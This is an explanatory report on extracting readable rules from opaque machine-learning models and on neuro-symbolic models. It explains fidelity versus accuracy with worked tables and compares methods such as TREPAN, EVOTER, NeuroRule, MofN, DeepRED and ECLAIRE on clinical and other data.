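# Rule extraction and neuro-symbolic models as interpretable alternatives to black-box predictors

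## Black-box models, explanations and rules

Rule extraction and neuro-symbolic modelling are two families of methods for making predictions in a form that people can read. Rule extraction derives if-then rules from a trained, opaque model. A neuro-symbolic model combines a neural network, which learns from examples, with explicit rules or logic. Researchers in both fields hope to match the accuracy of the best opaque models in tasks such as diagnosis and lending, while giving doctors and loan officers rules or logic they can check.

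A predictor is a procedure that takes the recorded facts of a case, called its features, and returns an output such as a diagnosis or a probability of default. Most predictors in this report come from machine learning, in which a program adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit past cases with known outcomes. A neural network is one such model, built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the result on. A large network has millions of weights or more, and reading them one by one explains almost nothing about its behaviour.

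### What makes a model a black box

A black-box model is a predictor whose computation is too complicated for a person to follow, or whose owner keeps it secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) separates these two senses, which call for different remedies. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a trade secret. According to Rudin, its documentation indicates that people could understand the model if the company published it. Publication would help much less with a deep neural network, because people can't follow its computation even when they have its weights.

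Opacity does little harm in many uses of machine learning. The field developed around low-stakes decisions such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, as *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out, but in a high-stakes decision even one false alarm or missed case may be too many. Lawmakers make a similar distinction based on what a system can affect. The EU's AI Act places tighter obligations on "high-risk" systems because of their potential effect on safety and fundamental rights, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* (2026). US federal guidance has a "high-impact" category that includes outputs used as the basis for decisions about civil rights or about access to housing, credit and employment, as summarised by ML Strategies (2025).

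The field of use alone does not determine whether a model needs to be interpretable. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) give the example of software that outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. This is a medical use, but a person can check and correct the outline afterwards, so an interpretable model is probably unnecessary.

### Three responses to opacity

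One response is to keep the black box and use a separate method to explain its outputs, which produces a post-hoc explanation. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes the two dominant methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME samples the black box's outputs and fits a small linear model to them to show which features mattered for one prediction. This linear model is a surrogate, meaning a simpler model trained to imitate a black box's outputs. It is local because it covers a single prediction, whereas a global surrogate imitates the black box across all cases. SHAP uses a formula from cooperative game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features.

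Rule extraction, the second response, produces a surrogate made of rules, usually a global one. The third is to build an inherently interpretable model instead of a black box. A person can read such a model's computation, so the model is its own explanation. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest only on models of this kind. The meaning of "readable" depends on the data. For a table of meaningful features, such as age or number of past strokes, it usually means that the model uses few conditions. Rudin and colleagues observe that this test makes no sense for photographs, because using only a few pixels would not make an image classifier readable. They also distinguish models whose whole calculation people can follow from models that reveal only part of it.

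People use extracted rules both as explanations of black-box models and as interpretable replacements for them. Suppose a hospital extracts rules from a neural network that predicts sepsis. If it replaces the network with the rules, the rules need to predict sepsis accurately. If it keeps the network and gives staff the rules as a description of it, the rules need to match the network's predictions, including the wrong ones, because a rule that corrects a mistake misinforms staff about what the network does. In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) called the first activity rule extraction *using* neural networks and the second rule extraction *for* neural networks, and complained that researchers were judging both by the same criteria.

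### The forms that rules take

Suppose a clinic wants to predict complications after surgery and has records of eight patients (invented here for illustration).

| Patient | Over 60 | Smoker | High blood pressure | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |
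| 7 | no | no | yes | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |

A complication occurs whenever at least two of the three conditions hold. The five models below all express this pattern and classify every patient correctly. The last column counts literals, the elementary conditions in a rule, such as "over 60".

| Form | The model | Literals |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | If over 60 and a smoker, predict a complication. Otherwise, if not over 60 and not a smoker, predict none. Otherwise, if blood pressure is high, predict a complication. Otherwise, predict none. | 5 |
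| Rule set | Predict a complication if (over 60 and smoker) or (over 60 and high blood pressure) or (smoker and high blood pressure). | 6 |
| Decision tree | Over 60? If yes, ask about smoking: smokers get "complication", and for non-smokers blood pressure decides. If no, ask about smoking: non-smokers get "none", and for smokers blood pressure decides. | 5 |
| m-of-n rule | Predict a complication if at least 2 of these 3 hold: over 60, smoker, high blood pressure. | 3 |
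| Points-based score | One point each for over 60, smoker and high blood pressure. Predict a complication at 2 points or more. | 3 |

In a rule list, the first rule that applies decides the prediction, so the meaning of each rule depends on the rules before it. The third rule above would be wrong on its own, since patient 7 has high blood pressure and no complication, but the second rule already covers patient 7. Rules in a rule set have no order. Here, any one rule that applies is enough for a positive prediction, though other rule sets combine their rules by voting or by weights. In a decision tree, each path from the first question to an answer amounts to a rule.

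The m-of-n form is less familiar, but it suits neural networks well because a unit that adds up similar weights and compares the sum with a threshold is in effect counting conditions. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, combine four rules into one: if 3 of {B, C, D, not E}, then A. The form is equivalent to "and" when m equals n, and to "or" when m is 1.

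A points-based score also lets conditions carry different weights or count against the prediction. Rudin reproduces one for the risk of arrest within three years of release. Five conditions about age and past arrests each add or subtract a point, and the total maps to a probability, from 11.9% at −1 to 95.3% at 4. Rudin also prints a complete rule list that the program CORELS learned from Florida records. Its rules apply in order, predicting arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

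Rule complexity is the total number of literals in a model. It is a rough measure of how hard the model is to read, and it depends on how one counts. The tree above has five questions, but writing out its six paths as separate rules takes 16 literals. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a mid-1990s paper by Craven and Shavlik, reports the number of questions and the number of symbols for each tree. On a task of recognising protein-coding regions in DNA, trees with ordinary one-feature questions averaged 155 questions and 155 symbols. Trees from a rival algorithm that allowed m-of-n questions averaged 66 questions but 455 symbols, so it is not obvious which trees are simpler.

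### Accuracy, fidelity and AUC

Accuracy is the share of cases on which a model's output matches the true outcome. Fidelity is the share of cases on which a surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates. Zhou writes both as formulas. Let *X* be a set of test cases, which the model's builders held back from training. Let *h*(*x*) be the true outcome for case *x*, *f*<sub>N</sub>(*x*) the network's output and *f*<sub>R</sub>(*x*) the output of the rules. Then

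fidelity = 1 − Prob{*x* in *X* : *f*<sub>R</sub>(*x*) ≠ *f*<sub>N</sub>(*x*)}

accuracy = 1 − Prob{*x* in *X* : *f*<sub>R</sub>(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*)}

Ten invented test cases show how much the two can differ. The black box gives each case a probability and predicts "yes" if that probability is at least 0.5. Rules A and Rules B are two surrogates for the black box.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
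|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Black box, probability | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Black box, prediction | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Rules A | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Rules B | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

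The black box is wrong on cases 4 and 10, so its accuracy is 80%. Rules A get both of those right but get case 3 wrong, so their accuracy is 90%. They disagree with the black box on all three cases, so their fidelity is 70%. Rules B always copy the black box, so their fidelity is 100% and their accuracy is also 80%. When the black box gets a yes-or-no question wrong, a surrogate must either repeat the error or disagree with the black box. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and resolves it according to what the rules are for. Rules A are better for replacing the black box, since fidelity is irrelevant there, but Rules B are better for explaining it, since Rules A gain their extra accuracy by misrepresenting what the black box predicts.

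The same thing happens with real data. On a task of recognising promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, Craven and Shavlik's network was right on 90.6% of test cases. The tree they extracted from it was right on 87.6% and agreed with the network on 85.7%. With two possible answers, those figures imply that the tree corrected about three in five of the network's mistakes and made new ones on nearly 9% of cases. High overall fidelity can also hide disagreement on the network's errors, the cases a person debugging it most wants to understand. If a network errs on 5% of cases, a surrogate with 95% fidelity might disagree with it on all of them. For that reason, *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a method for turning networks into rule lists, reports fidelity separately on the network's errors.

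AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten cases contain 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The black box orders 23 of them correctly, failing only where case 10 outranks case 4, so its AUC is 0.96. Rules A output only yes or no, not probabilities, so case 3 ties with all six negative cases. Counting each tie as half, as usual, gives 21 out of 24, or 0.88. The black box therefore has the higher AUC, although Rules A are more accurate. The result of comparing rules with black boxes can thus depend on which measure is used and whether the rules have probabilities attached.

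Neither AUC nor accuracy shows that a model is fit for use. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every probability in the table were divided by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.96, but the black box would predict "no" for everyone and its accuracy would drop to 60%. AUC also doesn't account for how serious mistakes are, and accuracy treats all mistakes as equally serious, which in medicine they almost never are. For women with an ovarian tumour, doctors often recommend advanced surgery once the probability of cancer reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour.

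Van Calster and colleagues still recommend that every study report AUC. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), however, finds no coherent way to use the ROC curve, which underlies AUC, to inform a clinical decision. A doctor needs the probability that a patient is ill given what is known about them, whereas the curve describes results among patients already known to be ill or healthy. This objection applies to treatment decisions, but AUC remains a reasonable way to compare how well two models rank the same cases.

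### From expert systems to neuro-symbolic models

People wrote the rules for the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s by hand. MYCIN, a medical system, could show its user which rules had led to a diagnosis, but such systems proved brittle in messy settings, and the field moved towards models that learn from data. Zhou traces rule extraction to a routine that Gallant published in 1988 for a simple network. By 1993 Towell and Shavlik were calling a trained network a "black box", and Craven and Shavlik followed with TREPAN, which derives a tree by querying the network. Deep learning later brought large gains in accuracy on images and text, and explanation received less attention. Interest returned around 2016, when the EU adopted its data protection regulation, the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI, and LIME appeared. *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review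 by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, covers 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that combine deep learning with rules or other symbols for explanation. About 29% extract symbols from a trained network, 26% use them in training, and 45% build hybrids of the two.

"Neuro-symbolic" is a loose term, and Stan and colleagues warn that "symbolic form alone does not guarantee interpretability". They review six types of design that the computer scientist Henry Kautz distinguished. One type includes ordinary language models because their inputs and outputs are words, although the processing in between is entirely neural and explains nothing by itself. In another, rules generate the training examples but are not used afterwards, so the finished predictor may be a plain neural network. A more promising design for interpretability uses a network to recognise named concepts in the raw input and a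 logical layer to infer the output from them. This leaves a trace of reasoning that a person can follow, but the trace starts only after the network has recognised the concepts.

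## Extracting rules by questioning a trained model

Query-based extraction, which the literature calls "pedagogical", runs a trained model on chosen inputs, records the outputs and fits rules to these examples. It works on any predictor that others can run, even if the owner keeps the computation secret. It can also generate an unlimited number of examples, whereas a program that learns from hospital records is limited to the patients the hospital treated. Choosing the inputs is difficult because a model gives an output for any input, including descriptions of patients who could not exist.

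### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN, a tree-extraction program that Craven and Shavlik introduced in 1995, uses a neural network as an oracle, a source that can label any case. The program first replaces the true outcomes in the training data with the network's predictions.

An ordinary tree-learning program divides its data at every question, so it chooses the questions near the bottom of the tree using only a few cases. TREPAN avoids this by generating new cases. It estimates from the training data how often each value of each feature occurs, draws cases from those estimates and labels them with the network. In the original experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases, real or generated, to choose each question.

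The generated cases must satisfy the conditions on the path from the top of the tree to the node in question. If the path requires a non-smoker over 60, the program draws an age from the part of the age distribution above 60, sets smoking to "no" and draws blood pressure freely. Paths that contain m-of-n questions take more work, because a case can satisfy them in several ways. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives an example with a number *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no feature *y* that is "yes" half the time. The path requires that *x* is above 0.4 and that either *x* is below 0.6 or *y* is "yes", or both. Once *x* is above 0.4, the last two conditions have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. The program picks one of them to enforce in proportion to these probabilities, choosing the condition on *x* with probability 2/5 and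 the condition on *y* with probability 3/5, and then draws the remaining values.

To choose a question, TREPAN first finds the single condition that best separates the network's labels. It then tries to extend that condition into an m-of-n question by adding one condition at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. For example, "2 of {a, b}" can become "2 of {a, b, c}" or "3 of {a, b, c}".

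The program also has to decide where to grow the tree next. It scores each node *n* that it could expand by

*f*(*n*) = reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*))

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The score is therefore the share of all cases on which the tree goes wrong at that node. A node with reach 0.4 and fidelity 0.95 scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A node with reach 0.1 and fidelity 0.7 scores 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first, although four times as many cases pass through the other. In practice this ordering matters less than one might expect. When Craven compared it with growing the tree one full level at a time, fidelity was almost the same on all six data sets. Its main benefit is that the user can stop at any number of questions.

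TREPAN stops dividing a node once it is confident that the network gives nearly every case there the same label. If all the labels so far agree, it keeps drawing cases until it has

*m* = *z*²(1 − ε) / ε

of them, where ε is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate and *z* comes from the normal distribution and depends on the confidence required. With 5% exceptions and 95% confidence, *z* is 1.645 and the node becomes a leaf after 52 identical labels. A single different label means that the node remains open for further division. The user also caps the size of the whole tree, at 15 questions in the original experiments.

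### What fidelity implies about accuracy

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on predicting heart disease, identifying promoters and protein-coding DNA, and predicting US representatives' party membership from their votes. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data. The last column of the table is calculated from the network's accuracy and the tree's fidelity, as explained below.

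| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Possible accuracy given fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 78.6–90.4% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 76.3–95.1% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 86.5–98.3% |
| Party membership | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 88.1–96.3% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. For protein-coding DNA, they were also far smaller than the 155-question trees described earlier, averaging 10 questions with 36 conditions. The m-of-n form does not account for the gain in accuracy, because a rival program that learned m-of-n trees from the data reached only 74.6% on heart disease. However, these are small experiments from the 1990s, and Craven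 says he chose the test problems because networks beat ordinary trees on them. The results show that extraction can preserve much of a network's advantage where it has one, but not how often networks have that advantage.

The limits in the last column follow from counting cases. Let *a* be the network's accuracy and *f* the surrogate's fidelity, and let *x* be the share of cases on which the network is right and the surrogate agrees with it. The other cases fall into three groups:

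- the network is right and the surrogate disagrees: *a* − *x*
- the network is wrong and the surrogate agrees: *f* − *x*
- the network is wrong and the surrogate disagrees: 1 − *a* − *f* + *x*

With two classes, a surrogate that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. Its accuracy is therefore *x* + (1 − *a* − *f* + *x*), or 1 − *a* − *f* + 2*x*. None of the groups can be negative, so when *a* + *f* is at least 1, *x* lies between *a* + *f* − 1 and the smaller of *a* and *f*. Substituting those two values gives

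*a* + *f* − 1 ≤ surrogate accuracy ≤ 1 − |*a* − *f*|

For heart disease, the lower limit is 0.845 + 0.941 − 1 = 0.786 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.096 = 0.904. A tree with 94% fidelity could therefore be almost six points less accurate than the network or almost six points more accurate. The measured accuracy of 81.8% gives *x* = 80.2%. The tree and the network disagreed on 5.9% of patients. The tree was right for 1.6% of all patients and the network for the other 4.3%.

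### Choosing which inputs to try

TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it can generate unrealistic combinations, such as a pregnant five-year-old. The network labels these cases too, but its training data did not constrain those labels. If the tree uses splits to describe the network's behaviour on such cases, fewer are left for real patients.

Craven measured the effect by changing how TREPAN chose its inputs. One version drew every value with equal probability, regardless of the data. Fidelity on real test cases fell considerably on three of the six data sets. Another version generated no cases and used only the training data, relabelled by the network. That lowered fidelity on three data sets and made little difference on two others, one of which already had 20,000 examples. On the sixth, which concerned faults in telephone lines, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95%. The features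 of a telephone line depend strongly on one another, so drawing them separately had produced misleading cases. More queries therefore help only if they resemble the cases the model will be used on.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use a richer description of the inputs, representing the training data as a weighted mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Features vary independently within each cluster, but the mixture can still capture some of the relationships between them. For example, one cluster might hold older patients with high blood pressure and another younger patients without it.

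This description also makes it easy to generate cases deep in the tree. An earlier method, born-again trees, drew cases from the whole population and discarded those that did not reach the node. If one case in a thousand reaches the node, that method discards the other 999. Bastani and colleagues instead multiply each cluster's weight by the probability that a case from it satisfies the path's conditions. They pick a cluster using the new weights and draw each feature from the permitted part of its curve, so every case reaches the node. They call this active sampling.

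They also prove that the method converges. Let *T*\* be the tree that the same step-by-step procedure would build with unlimited samples. For any ε and δ above zero, with enough samples per node, the extracted tree agrees with *T*\* on at least 1 − ε of cases, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem doesn't guarantee agreement with the black box, so a small tree can converge to *T*\* and still imitate the black box poorly. Convergence was slow in practice. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model with 2,000 samples per node, on average 52% of the questions matched between any two trees. With 20,000 samples, 67% matched. For born-again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%. A second run on the same model could therefore produce different questions, so one extracted tree may not be the only description of the model's logic.

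The trees had higher fidelity than those grown by CART, another standard tree-learning program, in all twelve comparisons on seven further prediction and control tasks, though many of the margins were small. On a random forest for breast cancer, the trees scored 0.957 and CART's scored 0.945 on F1, a measure that combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positives found.

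An extracted tree can be useful even when the model behind it is weak, as the diabetes example shows. The model was a random forest that predicted diabetes risk with an F1 of only 0.24 against true outcomes. In the tree extracted from it, patients over 50 with high cholesterol counted as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. This pattern was present in both the data and the forest. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor in the past year and might have received advice on preventing diabetes. If so, anyone using the forest to allocate preventive care would have withdrawn it from people who seemed healthy because they were already getting it. Overall feature importance scores did not reveal the problem, since it affected only this subgroup.

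### Rules from forests of trees

A random forest combines hundreds of decision trees, each grown from a random part of the data. Each path through a tree amounts to a readable rule, but a forest contains thousands of these rules, too many for anyone to read together, so the problem is choosing among them. Some methods take rules directly from the trees, which goes beyond querying the model, and others use only the forest's predictions.

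In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared twelve methods of both kinds. inTrees takes paths from the forest, deletes redundant conditions and assembles a rule list, preferring rules with fewer errors, then rules that cover more cases, then shorter rules. It measures errors against the true outcomes, so the list need not match the forest's predictions. In this comparison, SIRUS grows a new forest to fit the original forest's predictions. It allows only a few cut-points per feature so that the same paths recur across trees, and keeps the most frequent ones. RuleFit also grows new trees, turns each path into a yes-or-no feature and fits a weighted sum of these features, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. Another method selects the tree in the forest that most resembles the others.

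In a comparison by Mairhöfer and colleagues on 11 simulations and 67 real data sets, no method was best for everything. inTrees did best overall on the real classification tasks. On regression, where the output is a number, SLIM was the strongest general method. It grows a small tree with a separate linear formula at each leaf. The study held most models to about nine splits or conditions and restricted the forests' growth in a similar way, which probably made the forests easier to imitate than fully grown ones. *RCProb* (2026) reports a less favourable result for inTrees, which ranked fourth of five methods for fidelity on 23 classification data sets, behind a single decision tree, although its rules had the fewest conditions.

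The simulations also show that a surrogate can match a forest's predictions without using the same variables. When the true relationship was linear, a plain linear formula reproduced the forest's outputs well but relied on a rather different set of variables. Conversely, in two regression simulations, the tree selected as most typical used variables much as the forest did, but its predictions were the furthest from the forest's. In a noisy digit-recognition task, the model that best matched the forest was a tree trained on the true digits, without access to the forest's predictions. Two models can agree simply because both have learned the same facts about the world, so high fidelity is weak evidence that a surrogate explains how a black box reaches its outputs.

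Availability is a more practical obstacle. The main software archive for the R language removed the inTrees and SIRUS packages in January 2026 because nobody had fixed reported problems.

### Evolving rules to match a network

Tree-growing algorithms add one question at a time and never revise an early choice, while an evolutionary search can change whole rule sets. *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) keeps a population of rule sets, selects the better ones as parents and combines them. A child may take its first rules from one parent and the rest from the other, or merge the conditions of two rules that lead to the same output. Random mutations alter a threshold, add or delete a condition, or reorder the rules. The program rejects a mutation that creates a contradiction, such as "over 65 and under 50". Conditions can compare two features with each other and can include multipliers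 and powers, so a single condition may be harder to read than "over 60". A default rule covers every case that no other rule fits.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses the same search as EVOTER, but to imitate a neural network rather than to learn from true outcomes. A rule set's fitness is its fidelity to the network. Each rule that applies adds its weight to a class, and the rule set predicts the class with the largest total. The search runs for 200 generations with 100 rule sets in each. An earlier system, also called *NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 1995), prunes a network and reads rules from its hidden units.

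A second version also rewards conciseness, meaning low rule complexity. It scores accuracy and conciseness separately and favours rule sets that no other set beats on one measure without losing on the other. Each run therefore produces rule sets with a range of trade-offs between the two, and Kodavanti and colleagues report the most accurate set from each run.

They tested NeuroRule on three clinical data sets, covering breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, using a small network with two hidden layers. To test the models on unusual patients, they trained on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data and set aside the patients with extreme values. The table gives averages over ten runs. "Rules" were evolved for accuracy alone. "Synthetic" rules come from the same search using randomly generated inputs instead of patient records. The last column shows the number of conditions without and with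 the conciseness objective.

| Data and training range | Network, inside range | Rules, inside | Synthetic, inside | Network, outside range | Rules, outside | Synthetic, outside | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 92.7% | 75.9% | 90.9% | 86.7% | 38.6 → 1.5 |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 93.8% | 90.8% | 73.3 → 1.9 |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 92.5% | 89.9% | 82.4% | 98.7% | 93.3% | 88.7% | 64.4 → 2.5 |
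| Heart disease, 80% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 77.7% | 82.9% | 80.0% | 132.4 → 7.0 |
| Heart disease, 90% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 83.3% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 82.8% | 75.0 → 6.5 |
| Heart disease, 95% | 90.2% | 88.6% | 84.9% | 71.9% | 85.7% | 83.4% | 117.0 → 5.1 |
| Diabetes, 80% | 74.9% | 72.0% | 69.1% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 102.9 → 5.8 |
| Diabetes, 90% | 72.6% | 71.2% | 70.5% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 69.6% | 101.2 → 13.9 |
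| Diabetes, 95% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 70.8% | 70.1% | 196.8 → 10.1 |

The network beat the rules in eight of nine comparisons inside the training range, losing only on heart disease at the 80% split. The rules won seven of the nine comparisons outside that range, losing only on breast cancer and diabetes at the 95% split. Some of these figures are based on few patients. The breast cancer data contain 569 cases, so the 95% split leaves fewer than 30 outside the range, and each patient accounts for more than three percentage points.

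Kodavanti and colleagues report accuracy against true outcomes but not fidelity, although the search maximises fidelity. On breast cancer at 80%, the rules are 15 percentage points more accurate than the network outside the range, so by the counting argument above, they must disagree with it on at least 15% of those patients. The rules are therefore a promising replacement for the network outside the range, but they describe its behaviour there poorly.

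The conciseness objective brought every average down to 14 conditions or fewer. Accuracy barely changed, rising in eight of 18 comparisons and falling by at most 1.3 points in nine. On breast cancer, rule sets averaging one and a half conditions still reached 94.7% inside the range, which suggests that the task is too easy to reveal much about the method. With the conciseness objective in both systems, EVOTER's rule sets were smaller than NeuroRule's on heart disease at 95% and on diabetes at 90% and 95%. These results, from Kodavanti and colleagues' own figures, contradict their claim that NeuroRule's rule sets are consistently smaller.

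### Why imitation can beat the original data

When both systems were optimized only for accuracy, rules that imitated the network were more accurate than EVOTER's, which were learned from the true outcomes, in 15 of 18 comparisons. The network had learned from the same outcomes and added errors of its own, but it probably also removed noise. Suppose ten patients have almost identical readings and seven of them fall ill. A rule learner trained on the raw outcomes can raise its score by adding conditions that happen to pick out the three healthy patients, and those conditions will fail on new patients. A network that has learned the general trend predicts illness for all ten, so a rule learner trained on its predictions gains nothing by adding those conditions. On heart disease, TREPAN had the further advantage of being able to generate unlimited labelled cases, while C4.5 had to learn from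 about 270 patients.

When both systems used the conciseness objective, which favours short rules, NeuroRule beat EVOTER in only eight of 18 comparisons. A penalty on extra conditions also keeps a rule learner from fitting noise, so it may provide much of the benefit that seemed to require a network. On these three data sets, someone who has the patient records and wants a short, accurate rule set would gain little by training a network first.

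Imitation is more useful when privacy rules or a company's secrecy prevent the release of the records. Kodavanti and colleagues simulated this by drawing each feature at random between its lowest and highest values and labelling the results with the network. Compared with rules evolved on real inputs, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 7.5 points inside the training range and by up to 4.6 points outside it. They attribute the loss to regions where the network had little training data and its boundaries between classes are inaccurate. Random inputs fall in those regions far more often than real patients do, and the rules copy the network's mistakes there. Craven had seen the same effect thirty years earlier when TREPAN drew its inputs uniformly. His results suggest that an organisation that cannot share its records could partly remedy the problem by publishing how often each value of each feature occurs,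 so that others can draw more realistic inputs.

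## Extracting rules from a network's internal units

Unit-by-unit, or "decompositional", extraction derives rules from a network's weights and hidden units. It requires full access to the network, but it can use the network's learned intermediate features, which query-based methods do not examine.

### Rules for a single unit

The basic method treats each unit as either on or off. For example, a unit in the clinic's network might have four yes-or-no inputs and switch on when the weights of its "yes" inputs add up to more than 3.

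| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Over 60 | 2.1 |
| Smoker | 1.9 |
| High blood pressure | 2.0 |
| Exercises regularly | −0.3 |

Four inputs have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the unit is on for the eight that include at least two of the first three conditions. Exercise never changes the result, because the lowest sum for two of these conditions is 1.9 + 2.0 − 0.3 = 3.6 and the highest sum for one is 2.1. Deleting the redundant conditions leaves three rules, one for each pair.

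Each extra input doubles the number of combinations, and deleting redundant conditions can still leave too many rules. For example, a unit with 20 equally weighted inputs that needs ten of them to switch on has about a million input combinations. Describing it with the shortest possible "and" rules still takes 184,756 of them, one for each way of choosing ten inputs from 20. A single m-of-n rule, which requires at least 10 of the 20 inputs to be on, replaces them all.

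Towell and Shavlik's 1993 algorithm, MofN, finds such rules by sorting a unit's incoming weights into groups of similar size and replacing each weight with its group's average. It then deletes any group that cannot change whether the unit switches on, retrains the thresholds while holding the weights fixed, and writes one rule per unit. For the clinic's unit, MofN sets the first three weights to 2.0 and deletes the exercise weight. Exceeding 3 then takes at least two of the remaining conditions, so the rule is "at least 2 of these 3".

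Averaging is safe only if the weights in a group are similar. A unit with weights of 3, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2.5 depends on its first input alone. Averaging all three weights would make each 1.67 and produce the wrong rule, "at least 2 of these 3". Towell and Shavlik worked with networks whose starting weights encoded hand-written rules, which made groups of similar weights more likely than they are under ordinary training. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, note that MofN and related methods either assume a single hidden layer or require control over how the network is trained.

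Treating units as switches also fits many modern networks poorly. Their units often use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs zero if the weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise, so "on" covers everything from barely above zero to very large values.

### Working back through several layers

DeepRED, published in 2016, uses decision trees to choose the thresholds. It first grows a tree that predicts the network's output from the activations, or output values, of the last hidden layer. This gives rules such as "if unit 5 is above 0.4 and unit 9 is at most 0.1, predict cancer". For each condition in these rules, it grows another tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds. It repeats this layer by layer back to the inputs, replacing each condition with the rules that predict it.

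Substituting one layer's rules into another's makes the number of rules grow very quickly. Suppose a rule has three conditions and the trees produce five alternative rules for each. The alternatives can occur in any combination, so one rule becomes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. If each alternative has three conditions, each combined rule has nine, so going back one more layer could turn it into 5⁹ rules, almost two million. Errors also accumulate. If the rules for each layer are right in 97% of cases and their mistakes are independent, all three steps of a three-layer chain are right in only about 91%.

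REM-D (2021) uses C5.0, a newer tree-learning program, and substitutes rules as soon as it finds them. This saves memory, but the running time can still grow exponentially.

ECLAIRE, introduced by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, replaces whole rules instead of single conditions, so it doesn't have to combine every replacement for one condition with every replacement for the others. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict the network's output from that layer's activations. It then learns, directly from the inputs, when the whole "if" part of each rule is true. Three hidden-layer rules with five replacements each therefore become 15 rules. The final rule set combines the rules from all layers and predicts by majority vote. With C5.0 as the tree-learning program, the running time grows at most in proportion to the number of layers, the number of features and the cube of the number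 of training cases.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the three methods on a 2016 laptop, using C5.0 in each. They also ran a simple query-based method, which trains C5.0 on the network's predictions for the training cases without generating new cases. The table shows averages over five test splits for four of their six tasks.

| Task | Method | Accuracy | Fidelity | Rules | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
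| XOR (artificial) | Query-based | 52.6% | 53.0% | 1 | 0.2 |
| | DeepRED | 87.3% | 88.1% | 9,150 | 391 |
| | REM-D | 88.4% | 88.2% | 3,337 | 116 |
| | ECLAIRE | 91.8% | 91.4% | 87 | 4 |
| Breast cancer subtype | Query-based | 92.7% | 93.0% | 22 | 21 |
| | DeepRED | 92.0% | 92.3% | 4,141 | 329 |
| | REM-D | 91.9% | 92.3% | 1,573 | 155 |
| | ECLAIRE | 94.1% | 94.7% | 48 | 61 |
| Particle detection | Query-based | 91.5% | 94.1% | 151 | 87 |
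| | DeepRED | 84.2% | 86.4% | 263 | 3,983 |
| | REM-D | 85.2% | 87.3% | 1,183 | 2,981 |
| | ECLAIRE | 91.4% | 94.6% | 1,485 | 2,931 |
| Letter recognition | Query-based | 60.8% | 60.3% | 468 | 5 |
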